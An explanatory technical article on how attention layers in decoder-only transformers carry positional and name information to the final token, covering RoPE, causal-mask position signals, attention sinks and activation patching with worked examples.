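# How attention layers carry positional and numerical information to the final token in decoder-only transformers

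## How attention carries information to the final token

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes it as the standard architecture behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5. The network makes its prediction from a single vector, built at the last token of the prompt. So if the right continuation depends on which of two names came first, or on how many characters the current line already holds, attention layers have to carry that information from the tokens where it arises to the final token.

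If every word is one token and so is the full stop, the prompt "Ann arrived before Bob. The first to arrive was" has ten tokens. The final token is "was", and a good model continues with "Ann".

### From tokens to a prediction

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. At this point the vector at "was" reflects the word itself and, in some models, its place in the prompt, but nothing about Ann or Bob. The ten vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for the token at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ as

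$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The running sum $x_i$ is the residual stream at that position, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer to "embedding" because the vector soon holds much more than the token it started from. There is one stream per token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer writes the negative of it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that, apparently to free up room.

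After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at "was" into one score per word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The other nine streams also yield predictions, each for its own next token, but those predictions don't affect what follows "was". Information from earlier tokens can therefore influence the next word only if it reaches the final vector at "was". *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that certain distinct prompts produce final-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together, and that low-precision arithmetic can then erase the remaining difference. The model then gives both prompts the same continuation, even if the vectors at earlier tokens still hold the information that distinguishes them.

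The MLP layer cannot help with the transport. Its output at position $i$ is

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\left(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1}\right)\right)$$

with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and no position other than $i$ appears in it. (Some models, GPT-J among them, run the two parts side by side and leave $a_i^{\ell}$ out of the bracket, which changes nothing here.) Normalisation and unembedding also work on one position at a time. That leaves attention, which Geva and colleagues call "the only module that communicates information between positions". Without it, the model would have to continue the prompt from "was" alone, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, the best it could then do is learn which words tend to follow which.

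Two features of recent models complicate this picture, and both are worth checking for before applying the methods that follow. The first is that some models also use other kinds of layers to move information between tokens. According to the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference that compares published model designs, 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B are Gated DeltaNet layers, which pass a running summary from token to token, and the other 16 are attention layers. A 1.73-billion-parameter model that Liquid AI released in October 2026 uses short convolutions, which blend each token with a few tokens before it, in 13 of its 24 layers. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and Granite 4 among the other hybrids. In all of these models, information can still move between tokens when attention is turned off.

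The other complication is that a token may have several residual streams. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *mHC*, proposed a constrained way of widening the residual stream into parallel ones, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that uses four. Before each layer, the model mixes the streams into one vector, and afterwards it spreads the result back over all of them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams. They set streams 0 and 2 to zero together, measured the change in the output probabilities, and then restored one of the two. Restoring stream 0 alone reversed about 81 percent of the change, and restoring stream 2 alone reversed about 75 percent. An experimenter who disturbs only one of these streams could easily mistakenly conclude that it holds nothing important.

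### What one attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Their outputs simply add up, so it is fair to study them one by one. Each head multiplies every token's stream (after normalisation) by three weight matrices of its own, which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$:

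$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The second case is the causal mask. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so a position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. "Bob" can read from "Ann", "Ann" cannot read from "Bob", and only "was" has access to the whole prompt. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average the values before an output matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream:

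$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Many models narrow the mask further. In the Marin base model that the *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists for November 2026, 36 of the 48 layers attend only within a window of 2,048 tokens. Information from outside that window can reach the final token only through the other 12 layers or by passing through intermediate tokens.

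Elhage and colleagues split this computation into two halves. The QK half determines the attention weights, and its query and key matrices appear only as the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. The OV half determines what the head writes given those weights, and its value and output matrices likewise appear only as the product $W_O W_V$. You can separate the two halves by recording every attention weight on one run of the model and forcing those weights on a second run. The QK half then has no effect, and each head becomes a fixed linear map from the streams it reads to the stream it writes.

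Because of this split, the query affects only how much a token passes on, not what it passes on. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a head that raises the chance of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". To do so, the head must attend from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV half must turn "keep" into higher scores for both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore unavoidably favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as well.

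A large attention weight doesn't guarantee that a head has moved much information. When nothing in the prompt matches the query, heads often attend to a default token, such as the start of the text, whose value vector tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

### Why layer n sees only the layers below it

The streams $x_j$ in these equations are the ones that enter the layer, so a head in layer 10 computes its keys and values from the token embeddings plus whatever layers 1 to 9 have added. If the model doesn't compute that Ann came first until layer 12, and stores this at "Ann", attention can move it to "was" in layer 13 at the earliest, and only the layers from there on can use it at "was". What the last layer writes at "Ann" never reaches "was".

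When a model generates text, it has already run the earlier tokens through every layer and stored their keys and values in memory (the "KV cache"), but a new token can't start from the deepest of those results. The blogger nostalgebraist explains why in *information flow in transformers*. During training, the model processes all positions of a text at once, layer by layer, which makes training fast on modern chips. If layer 1 at one token needed the last layer's output at the previous token, the model would have to finish each token before starting the next.

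*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) offers evidence that the rule makes models answer some questions incorrectly. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9b-it on prompts with ambiguous words. In one example, a speaker holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature. Accuracy fell sharply when they padded the prompts with up to five unrelated sentences. The question tokens attended most to "bank" in the middle layers, and by about layer 20 the final token's vector already showed which answer the model would give. If "bank" acquires its riverside meaning after that, it is too late to affect the answer. Accuracy rose when the researchers took the vector at "bank" from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one. It rose even when they held the vector fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing can't be the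 reason. They tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, so the measured gain is an upper bound. But random noise helped far less, even with its own search.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, report something similar for questions that chain two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, which it tends to do at the token "Imagine" in the early layers, before it can identify Yoko Ono. With the best choice of layers, moving a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one could repair up to 66 percent of the failures. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues instead that the early layers recall the needed entity too weakly and the moved vector compensates for this, which would explain the repairs without assuming that anything arrived late. The rule itself follows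 from the equations, but it is still unclear how many wrong answers it explains.

In a few new models, "layer n" is also ambiguous because some layers run more than once. According to the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, for 106 layer applications from 78 distinct layers. The information available to a head depends on the order in which layers run, so a head in layer 30 can, on its second pass, use information that layer 50 wrote on the first.

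### Position that guides reading and position that a head copies

Go back to "was" and suppose that some head gives it a score of 4 for "Ann" and 1 for "Bob", with scores for the other tokens so low that they drop out. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the weights are $54.6/57.3 \approx 0.95$ and $2.7/57.3 \approx 0.05$. Suppose also that the values hold a code for order, $(1,0)$ for "first" at "Ann" and $(0,1)$ for "second" at "Bob", and that the output matrix passes them on unchanged. The head writes

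$$0.95\,(1,0) + 0.05\,(0,1) = (0.95,\ 0.05)$$

into the stream at "was". The final token now holds a position, a vector that stands for "first" with a trace of "second".

If the scores stay the same but the values now encode names, with $(1,0)$ for Ann and $(0,1)$ for Bob, the head writes the same two numbers, but they mean "mostly Ann". The scores may well depend on position, if the key at "Ann" marks it as the first name and the query at "was" matches that mark. Even then, the head uses position only to find the right token, and its output carries the name without any positional information.

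Swapping the two names in the prompt tells these cases apart, provided the head goes on favouring whichever name comes first:

| What the values hold | "Ann arrived before Bob" | "Bob arrived before Ann" |
|---|---|---|
| Order | (0.95, 0.05), mostly "first" | (0.95, 0.05), mostly "first" |
| Name | (0.95, 0.05), mostly "Ann" | (0.05, 0.95), mostly "Bob" |

The attention weights are the same in all four cells, with 0.95 on the earlier name and 0.05 on the later one. So a plot of attention weights can't show whether positional information reached the final token, even if the pattern looks positional. A head might also attend to "Ann" only because the question mentions her, but copy the fact that she came first. A value vector has dozens of dimensions, so one head can easily carry both the name and its order.

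Some heads in trained models use position only to determine where they read. In the two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, one first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. Relative position determines where it reads, and it copies the identity of the token there. Second-layer heads, which Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, use this information to continue repeated text. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once and the text has again reached "Mrs". At the earlier "Dursley", the first-layer head has stored the information that the previous token was "Mrs". The second-layer head's query at the new "Mrs" matches that information, and the head copies "Dursley". Attention heads in these models cannot copy the position signal, because it is added to the inputs of the queries and keys but not the values. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), now in wide use, also acts only on queries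 and keys.

More recent work has begun to isolate the features that determine where a head attends. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional features in the tokens that cause a head to attend where it does. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces that encode such features in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, including some that help track which items in a prompt belong together. It then splits the pre-softmax attention score into the contribution of each feature. This explains why a head attends to a particular token, but what the head then writes depends on the OV circuit and must be tested separately.

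### Token index, ordinal position and count

"Position" can mean several things, and a model may encode one of them without the others. The token index is a token's place in the whole prompt. In "Ann arrived before Bob", the token "Bob" has index 4 (or 3 in most software, which counts from zero). The ordinal position is an item's place among items of its own kind, so Bob is the second name. A count is a quantity that accumulates over the tokens, such as the number of characters since the last line break, which is 22 after "Bob". The token index is also a kind of count, but it increases by one at every token, while a character count increases by the token's length.

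Small edits to the prompt pull the three apart:

| Start of the prompt | Token index of "Bob" | Ordinal position among names | Characters through "Bob" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann arrived before Bob | 4 | second | 22 |
| Yesterday Ann arrived before Bob | 5 | second | 32 |
| Ann came before Bob | 4 | second | 19 |
| Ann told Cy Bob | 4 | third | 15 |

Many experiments generate their prompts from a single template, so a name's order among the names tends to correlate with its token position. If the second name is always the fourth token, a classifier trained to recognise "second name" from the model's vectors may actually be recognising "fourth token". It would score perfectly on those prompts but make errors when a word such as "Yesterday" is added at the start, because the second name would no longer be the fourth token.

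## Where positional information comes from

A classifier can detect "fourth token" in the vector at "Bob" only if the model has put that information there. The information can come from position vectors that the model adds at the input, from the rotation of queries and keys, or from the causal mask, which gives each token a different number of earlier tokens to attend to. These sources leave different information in the residual stream, so it helps to know which ones a model has before tracing how that information moves.

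### Learned embeddings

GPT-2 starts from the sum of two vectors at each position:

$$x_i^{0} = e_i + p_i$$

Here $e_i$ encodes the token, and $p_i$ is one of 1,024 vectors learned in training, one for each token index. The stream at "Bob" therefore encodes its index, 4, before the first layer runs. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the stream, so a head can attend based on the index and can also copy it. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the values contained no positional information. According to the blog post *gpt2 positional encs*, GPT-2's token and position embeddings lie in roughly orthogonal subspaces, so a head can read one with little interference from the other.

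The positional code soon changes form. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, approximate its form after the first MLP layer as $\mathrm{MLP}(p_i) + p_i$. When they swapped these transformed codes between positions 1 and 2 at the output of that layer, the average attention that later layers paid to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.035. When they made the same swap with the raw vectors $p_i$, it was 0.557. Someone searching layer 6 for the original position vectors could easily miss positional information present in another form.

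### RoPE

Most current open models use RoPE instead. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among them. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. Each head splits its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token index. In a head of size $d_h$, plane $c$ turns by

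$$g_c = \theta^{-2(c-1)/d_h}$$

radians per token. The base $\theta$ is 10,000 in the original design and 500,000 in Llama 3. The fastest plane turns by one radian per token, about 57 degrees, and the slowest by roughly $1/\theta$ radians.

Write $R^i$ for all the rotations at index $i$ together. The score from the previous section then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R^i q_i)^{\top}(R^j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

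because transposing a rotation reverses it, so that $(R^i)^{\top}R^j = R^{-i}R^j = R^{j-i}$. Only the offset $j-i$ remains. The same key at token 3 and query at token 7 would get the same score at tokens 103 and 107.

In a single plane, the contribution to the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$) is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((j-i)\,g_c + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ are the angles of query and key before rotation. Those angles depend on what the tokens are. The content of a key can therefore shift the distance at which a plane responds most, which is why the paper on polar coordinates argues that RoPE mixes "what" with "where".

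RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values. If a head at "was" attends to "Bob", six places back, it copies whatever the residual stream at "Bob" holds, and RoPE has added neither "fourth token" nor "six places back" to that stream. A RoPE head can therefore use position to choose which token to attend to without writing that position into the residual stream. If a later layer uses the position itself, that information has to come from another source.

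### What the causal mask supplies

Take a model with no positional encoding at all, and give it a special start token at the beginning of every prompt, as many models have. Suppose that one head attends evenly to all the tokens it can see, and that its value is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. At position $i$ there are $i$ visible tokens, so the head writes

$$\frac{1}{i}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{i}$$

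The residual stream now contains the token index, but neighbouring positions quickly become hard to tell apart. Position 10 gets 0.1000 and position 11 gets 0.0909, a gap of 0.0091. The gap between positions 100 and 101 is about 0.0001, which is about 92 times smaller. In general, the gap between positions $i$ and $i+1$ is $1/(i(i+1))$. If the model rounded these values to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, some neighbouring positions would share a value from about position 180 onwards.

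The mark on the start token is essential. If every token had the same value, the average would be the same at every position, and the head would write no positional information.

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of a model without positional encodings can recover every token's absolute position, and that later layers can then base their attention on relative distance. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When they trained such models, the attention patterns most resembled those of a model with T5's explicit relative encoding.

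There is good evidence that trained models acquire absolute position this way. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with no positional encoding, and it predicted text almost as well as one with learned position embeddings (perplexity 13.10 against 13.05, where lower is better). They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal vectors, to predict each token's index from 0 to 1,023. The probes did no better than chance at the first layer, found a clear signal within four layers, and by the middle of the network did about as well as on the model with learned embeddings. Their predictions became less precise later in the sequence, as the $1/i$ calculation would suggest. The model also relied on token order. Shuffling the tokens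 before the one it had to predict raised its loss from about 4 to about 11.

If the causal mask supplies positional information, a model with neither the mask nor positional encodings should fail. Haviv and colleagues trained such a model to fill in missing words, and it reached a perplexity of 147, while the versions with positional encodings reached about 4. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) studies models that have RoPE but no causal mask. A probe for absolute position explained between 6 and 32 percent of the variance in these models, depending on the layer, compared with up to 99 percent in models with absolute embeddings. RoPE alone evidently puts little absolute position into the residual stream.

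Researchers disagree about the form the mask's positional signal takes. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as the variance of the attention output, which shrinks at later positions even in a model with random weights. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) instead identifies it as the similarity between vectors, which is higher for nearby positions than for distant ones after one layer of causal attention.

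An evenly attending head produces both effects. Let the values be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The average of $i$ of them has squared length $1/i$, which is the shrinkage. For two positions $i < j$, the averages have the first $i$ tokens in common, and their cosine similarity works out as

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \sqrt{i/j}$$

That gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for positions 10 and 20, and 0.995 for positions 100 and 101. Similarity therefore also becomes a poor guide to exact position later in the text.

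Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals in small models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits. They counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. This happened about half the time before the first attention layer and at least 80 percent of the time after it. Vector length tracked token order well in untrained models but less reliably after training, and in one example the last layer reversed the trend. This suggests that similarity is a more durable signal than variance. But the models had about 10 million parameters and read at most a few dozen tokens, so the result may not carry over to large models.

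### Absolute position in models with RoPE

Models with RoPE also have a causal mask, so they should pick up some absolute position as well. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for it in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They ran 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens through each model and sampled 4,000 query–key pairs per head. One regression predicted the attention score from the offset alone, with a free parameter for every offset, so that it could fit any curve RoPE might produce. Another regression also had the two positions $i$ and $j$. The measure of leakage is the extra share of variance that the positions explain:

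$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset and positions}} - R^2_{\text{offset only}}$$

The average over heads was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, so absolute position typically accounts for one or two percent of the variation in scores. Some heads depend on it much more, and the highest value was 0.24, in Mistral. The Llama average hardly changed on strings of random tokens, so it probably does not just reflect the typical wording of article openings.

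Ruscio and colleagues then removed the mask, so that every token could attend to the whole passage. The leakage fell to 35 percent of its former value in Llama, 12 percent in Mistral and 9 percent in Qwen. With the mask in place, the leakage was concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama it was 0.296 for queries in the first five positions, 0.080 in the next seven and 0.032 in the thirteen after that. One would expect this pattern from the mask, because the softmax at position $i$ divides by a sum of $i$ terms, and one additional term matters much more when there are five than when there are two hundred.

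The paper also divides the leakage between two sources by subtraction. It attributes the leakage that remains without the mask to the residual stream, and the rest to the mask. This assumes that the two contributions add up, and that removing the mask leaves the other computations roughly unchanged, even though the models were trained with it. As an indirect check, Ruscio and colleagues disabled RoPE in two different ways, which on their assumption should raise the leakage by the same factor. The factors were nearly the same in Mistral (2.14 and 2.12) but not in Qwen (3.24 and 2.42).

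The percentages have other problems. The residual stream's share is 12 percent across all of Mistral's heads, but in the layer-by-layer analysis it starts at about 50 percent and rises. An average can't be lower than every value that goes into it, so the two analyses must have measured different things. In the first layer, scores depend only on token embeddings and RoPE, and the mask applies afterwards. Removing the mask should therefore change nothing there, but the reported 50 percent share means that half the leakage disappeared. The direction of the result agrees with the earlier work on models without encodings, but I would not rely on the exact split.

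<br>

Part of the positional information that remains without the causal mask seems to come from the start token. Under causal attention, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral begin every prompt with the same start token, and its vector was identical across eight prompts. Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask in Llama-3.2-3B and replaced the start token's embedding with that of a random token. This reduced the remaining leakage in the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068, about 40 percent. Without the mask, however, the first token can also attend to the rest of the passage, so the argument that its vector is fixed no longer strictly applies.

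The remaining leakage has no obvious source. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the single direction that best predicts position reduced leakage by 3 percent. Switching off the 52 heads that read most from the start token reduced it by 8 percent, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17 percent. Deleting one direction is therefore a poor way to remove absolute position information from a model.

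Two other papers suggest how much positional information reaches the residual stream and the values. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated the same 2,048 tokens 64 times. Before rotation, the queries at the input were identical in every copy, but the hidden states drifted apart across layers. The paper attributes the drift to RoPE, although later copies also have more tokens to read from, so the causal mask may contribute. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a model that compresses the content of its keys and values into a small vector and handles RoPE separately. A probe predicted which sixteenth of the text a token was in. Halfway up the network, it was right 37 percent of the time from the residual stream and 22 percent from the compressed vector. Accuracy from the compressed vector ranged from 13 to 22 percent across layers. The paper describes this as near chance, but guessing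 among 16 equal bins would be right about 6 percent of the time, so a head in that model could still copy a rough position.

### Previous-token heads

RoPE makes it easy to build a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token. If $\phi_k - \phi_q = g_c$, each plane's contribution is proportional to $\cos((j-i+1)\,g_c)$, which peaks at $j = i-1$. In the fastest plane, which turns by 1 radian per token, the cosine is 1 at the previous token and 0.54 at the tokens on either side of it. If the query and key lengths scale these values to scores of 10 and 5.4, the previous token gets about 99 times the weight of either neighbour. In a plane that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the cosines differ by less than a hundred-millionth, so a head relying on that plane would give the three tokens almost equal weight.

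One fast plane isn't enough to pick out the previous token, because it makes almost a full turn in six tokens. At the token seven places back, the cosine returns to nearly its maximum, 0.96. Several fast planes with slightly different speeds solve this, since they all line up only at the previous token.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, found heads very close to this construction in Gemma 7B. Most of the model's heads rely mainly on slow planes, but a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the current token make heavy use of the fastest ones. They also proved that a head without positional encoding cannot produce either pattern. The proof uses repeated tokens, which such a head cannot tell apart. This is consistent with the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues,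 which first writes position into the stream and leaves relative distance to later layers.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, shows that the way a model encodes position affects how its previous-token heads work. Across seven models, the strongest of these heads depended on rotation in the RoPE models. In models with learned embeddings, they looked more like heads that match content, as they would if they matched the position vectors of neighbouring tokens. Li then removed the part of the RoPE computation that distinguishes a step back from a step forward, one head at a time. In all three RoPE models, the removal that most damaged the copying of repeated text was in one of the two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token. It raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. Removing it from most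 other previous-token heads made almost no difference. Small models that Li trained with this part suppressed still learned the task, but took about 1.4 times as long.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a head reads by position by swapping blocks of a list in the prompt. The prompt, given to Gemma-2-2b-it, lists 256 people and their favourite colours and ends with a question about one person. A head is positional if each place in the list keeps its attention weight after the swap, and symbolic if the weight moves with the content. Early layers were more positional and late layers more symbolic. Only a head that attends evenly to everything can fully meet both definitions, and such heads are the ones that can turn the causal mask into a position code. The blog post *positional kernels of attention heads*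 reports that GPT-2 has at least one head that attends almost evenly, head 5 in the first layer.

Urrutia and colleagues agree with Barbero and colleagues that slow planes are associated with symbolic reading and faster ones with positional reading. But they find that the fastest planes give nearly even attention, whereas Barbero and colleagues find that previous-token heads use them. The results may differ because Urrutia and colleagues average attention over whole blocks of tokens, and a plane that turns by a radian per token can go through most of a cycle within one block.

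### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that many heads attend to by default. It looks like the most important token on a plot of attention weights, so one might guess that it holds a summary of the text.

Ruscio and colleagues found no such summary. In Qwen-2.5-3B, a probe trained to distinguish four topics was 22 percent accurate at the positions receiving the most attention, slightly below chance. The causal mask guarantees this result for a sink at the first token, because no information from later tokens can reach it. Heads that attend to the first token instead pick up its identity. Qwen doesn't insert a start token, so its first token varies. In two heads of layer 5, the identity of that token explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance in the main component of the output. In Llama and Mistral, the start token never changes, so the heads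 that attend to it output a nearly constant vector.

Attention sinks follow a particular token in some models and a particular position in others. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, a strong sink appeared there. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the first token's embedding, and average attention to the sink barely changed, from 0.563 to 0.561. When they replaced the first position's position embedding with the second's, attention fell to 0.017. They conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits.

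A sink could still carry position through the strength of its signal. Suppose the first token gets a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. The weight on the sink at position $i$ is then

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + i - 1}$$

which is 0.858 at position 10 and 0.845 at position 11, and 0.355 at position 100 and 0.353 at position 101. The gap at 100 is about 0.0023, some 23 times as large as with even attention. The value vector at the sink is often small, which would weaken the signal, but a constant direction whose size varies with the token index is worth checking for.

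### Telling the sources apart

Software for running these models usually lets the experimenter set the position indices separately from the tokens, so one source of positional information can be changed while the others stay fixed. The table lists the expected effects in the first layer, before the sources mix.

| Test | Learned embeddings | RoPE | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the stream before the first attention layer | Finds the token index | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
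| Add 100 to every position index | Position code changes | Scores stay the same | Code stays the same |
| Add 100 only to the indices in the second half of the prompt | Position code changes there | Scores between the halves change | Code stays the same |
| Hide some early filler tokens, keep all indices | Position code stays the same | Scores for visible tokens stay the same | Code changes |

Adding 100 to every position index is an especially clean test because, in a model that uses only RoPE, the final prediction shouldn't change, apart from rounding error. Putting 100 extra tokens at the start of the prompt, by contrast, changes how many tokens each original token can attend to, which alters the positional information from the causal mask.

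Attention heads can use position to choose which tokens to read, or they can copy positional information to the final token. An experiment can separate the two by saving the attention weights from a normal run and reusing them in a second run with different position indices. In a RoPE model, changing the indices can't affect the output of this second run, because the rotation affects only the attention weights. In a model with learned position embeddings, the heads will copy the new position vectors. If the final token in a RoPE model still responds to position when the weights are fixed, the values must already contain positional information, and the causal mask and the start token are the first sources to check.

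The content of ordinary text can also indicate position, since documents tend to open with titles and introductions. Repeating one passage many times, as in *Short Data, Long Context*, removes most of this information. A position code may also be unrelated to the token index. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* suggests that models represent facts such as "second name in the sentence", and such a code should stay the same when token indices change, as long as the names keep their order.

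## Finding the tokens and layers that hold the information

A probe can often recover a token's position from many residual stream vectors by the middle layers of a model, but much of that information may not affect the model's next-token prediction. Activation patching tests which of these vectors the prediction depends on. An experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how much the prediction changes.

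### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic steps. Applied to the question of who arrived first, they start from two prompts that differ in a single token:

- "Ann arrived before Bob. The first to arrive was" (answer: "Ann")
- "Ann arrived after Bob. The first to arrive was" (answer: "Bob")

Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although both are ordinary sentences. The experiment then goes as follows.

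1. Check that the two prompts line up token by token and that the model answers both correctly.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the residual stream at every token after every layer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the stream at one token, after one layer, with the saved clean vector. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the new output, and repeat for every other token and layer.

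The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the model's score for "Ann" minus its score for "Bob". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt, and 2 on the corrupted prompt after one vector has changed. The normalised score is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2+1}{3+1} = 0.75$$

so this one vector restored three quarters of the difference between the prompts. A score of 0 means that the copy had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely. The score becomes unreliable when the two prompts give similar outputs. If the gap is only 0.2, a shift of 0.1 already counts as 0.5. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps only facts with a large enough gap, and only those whose right and wrong answers are single tokens.

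In a 12-layer model, part of the resulting grid might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Vector copied after layer | "Ann" | "before" | "Bob" | "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the input) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The information that separates the prompts starts at "before". By layer 8 most of it is at "Bob", and it reaches "was" in the last third of the model. The scores in a row don't have to sum to 1, because two tokens can hold overlapping copies of the same information.

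Some of these cells can have only one correct value, so they are useful for catching programming errors. The "Ann" column must be zero because the causal mask makes the vector at "Ann" the same in both runs. Copying the input vector at "before" turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score for that cell must be 1. After the last layer, only the vector at "was" affects the prediction, so a strong score there is expected.

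Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then patching smaller parts, such as the output of one attention layer, one MLP layer or one head. For a 12-layer model and a ten-token prompt, patching the residual stream at every layer and token takes 130 runs, including the inputs to the first layer. Patching every head at every token takes another 1,440 if each layer has 12 heads. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring a small sample of the effects exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the others.

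### Changing the position or the name

The prompts above differ in only one word, but that difference changes both which person is the answer and whether that person is named first or second in the sentence. We can change one without the other by also swapping the names.

| Start of the prompt | Answer | Place of the answer among the names | Change from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann arrived before Bob | Ann | first | none |
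| Bob arrived before Ann | Bob | first | name only |
| Bob arrived after Ann | Ann | second | place only |
| Ann arrived after Bob | Bob | second | both |

All four prompts have ten tokens and the same ending. Patching between the first two identifies the vectors that carry the name. In the early layers, copying the vectors at both names together works best, because copying only one effectively produces a prompt like "Ann arrived before Ann", which has no sensible answer.

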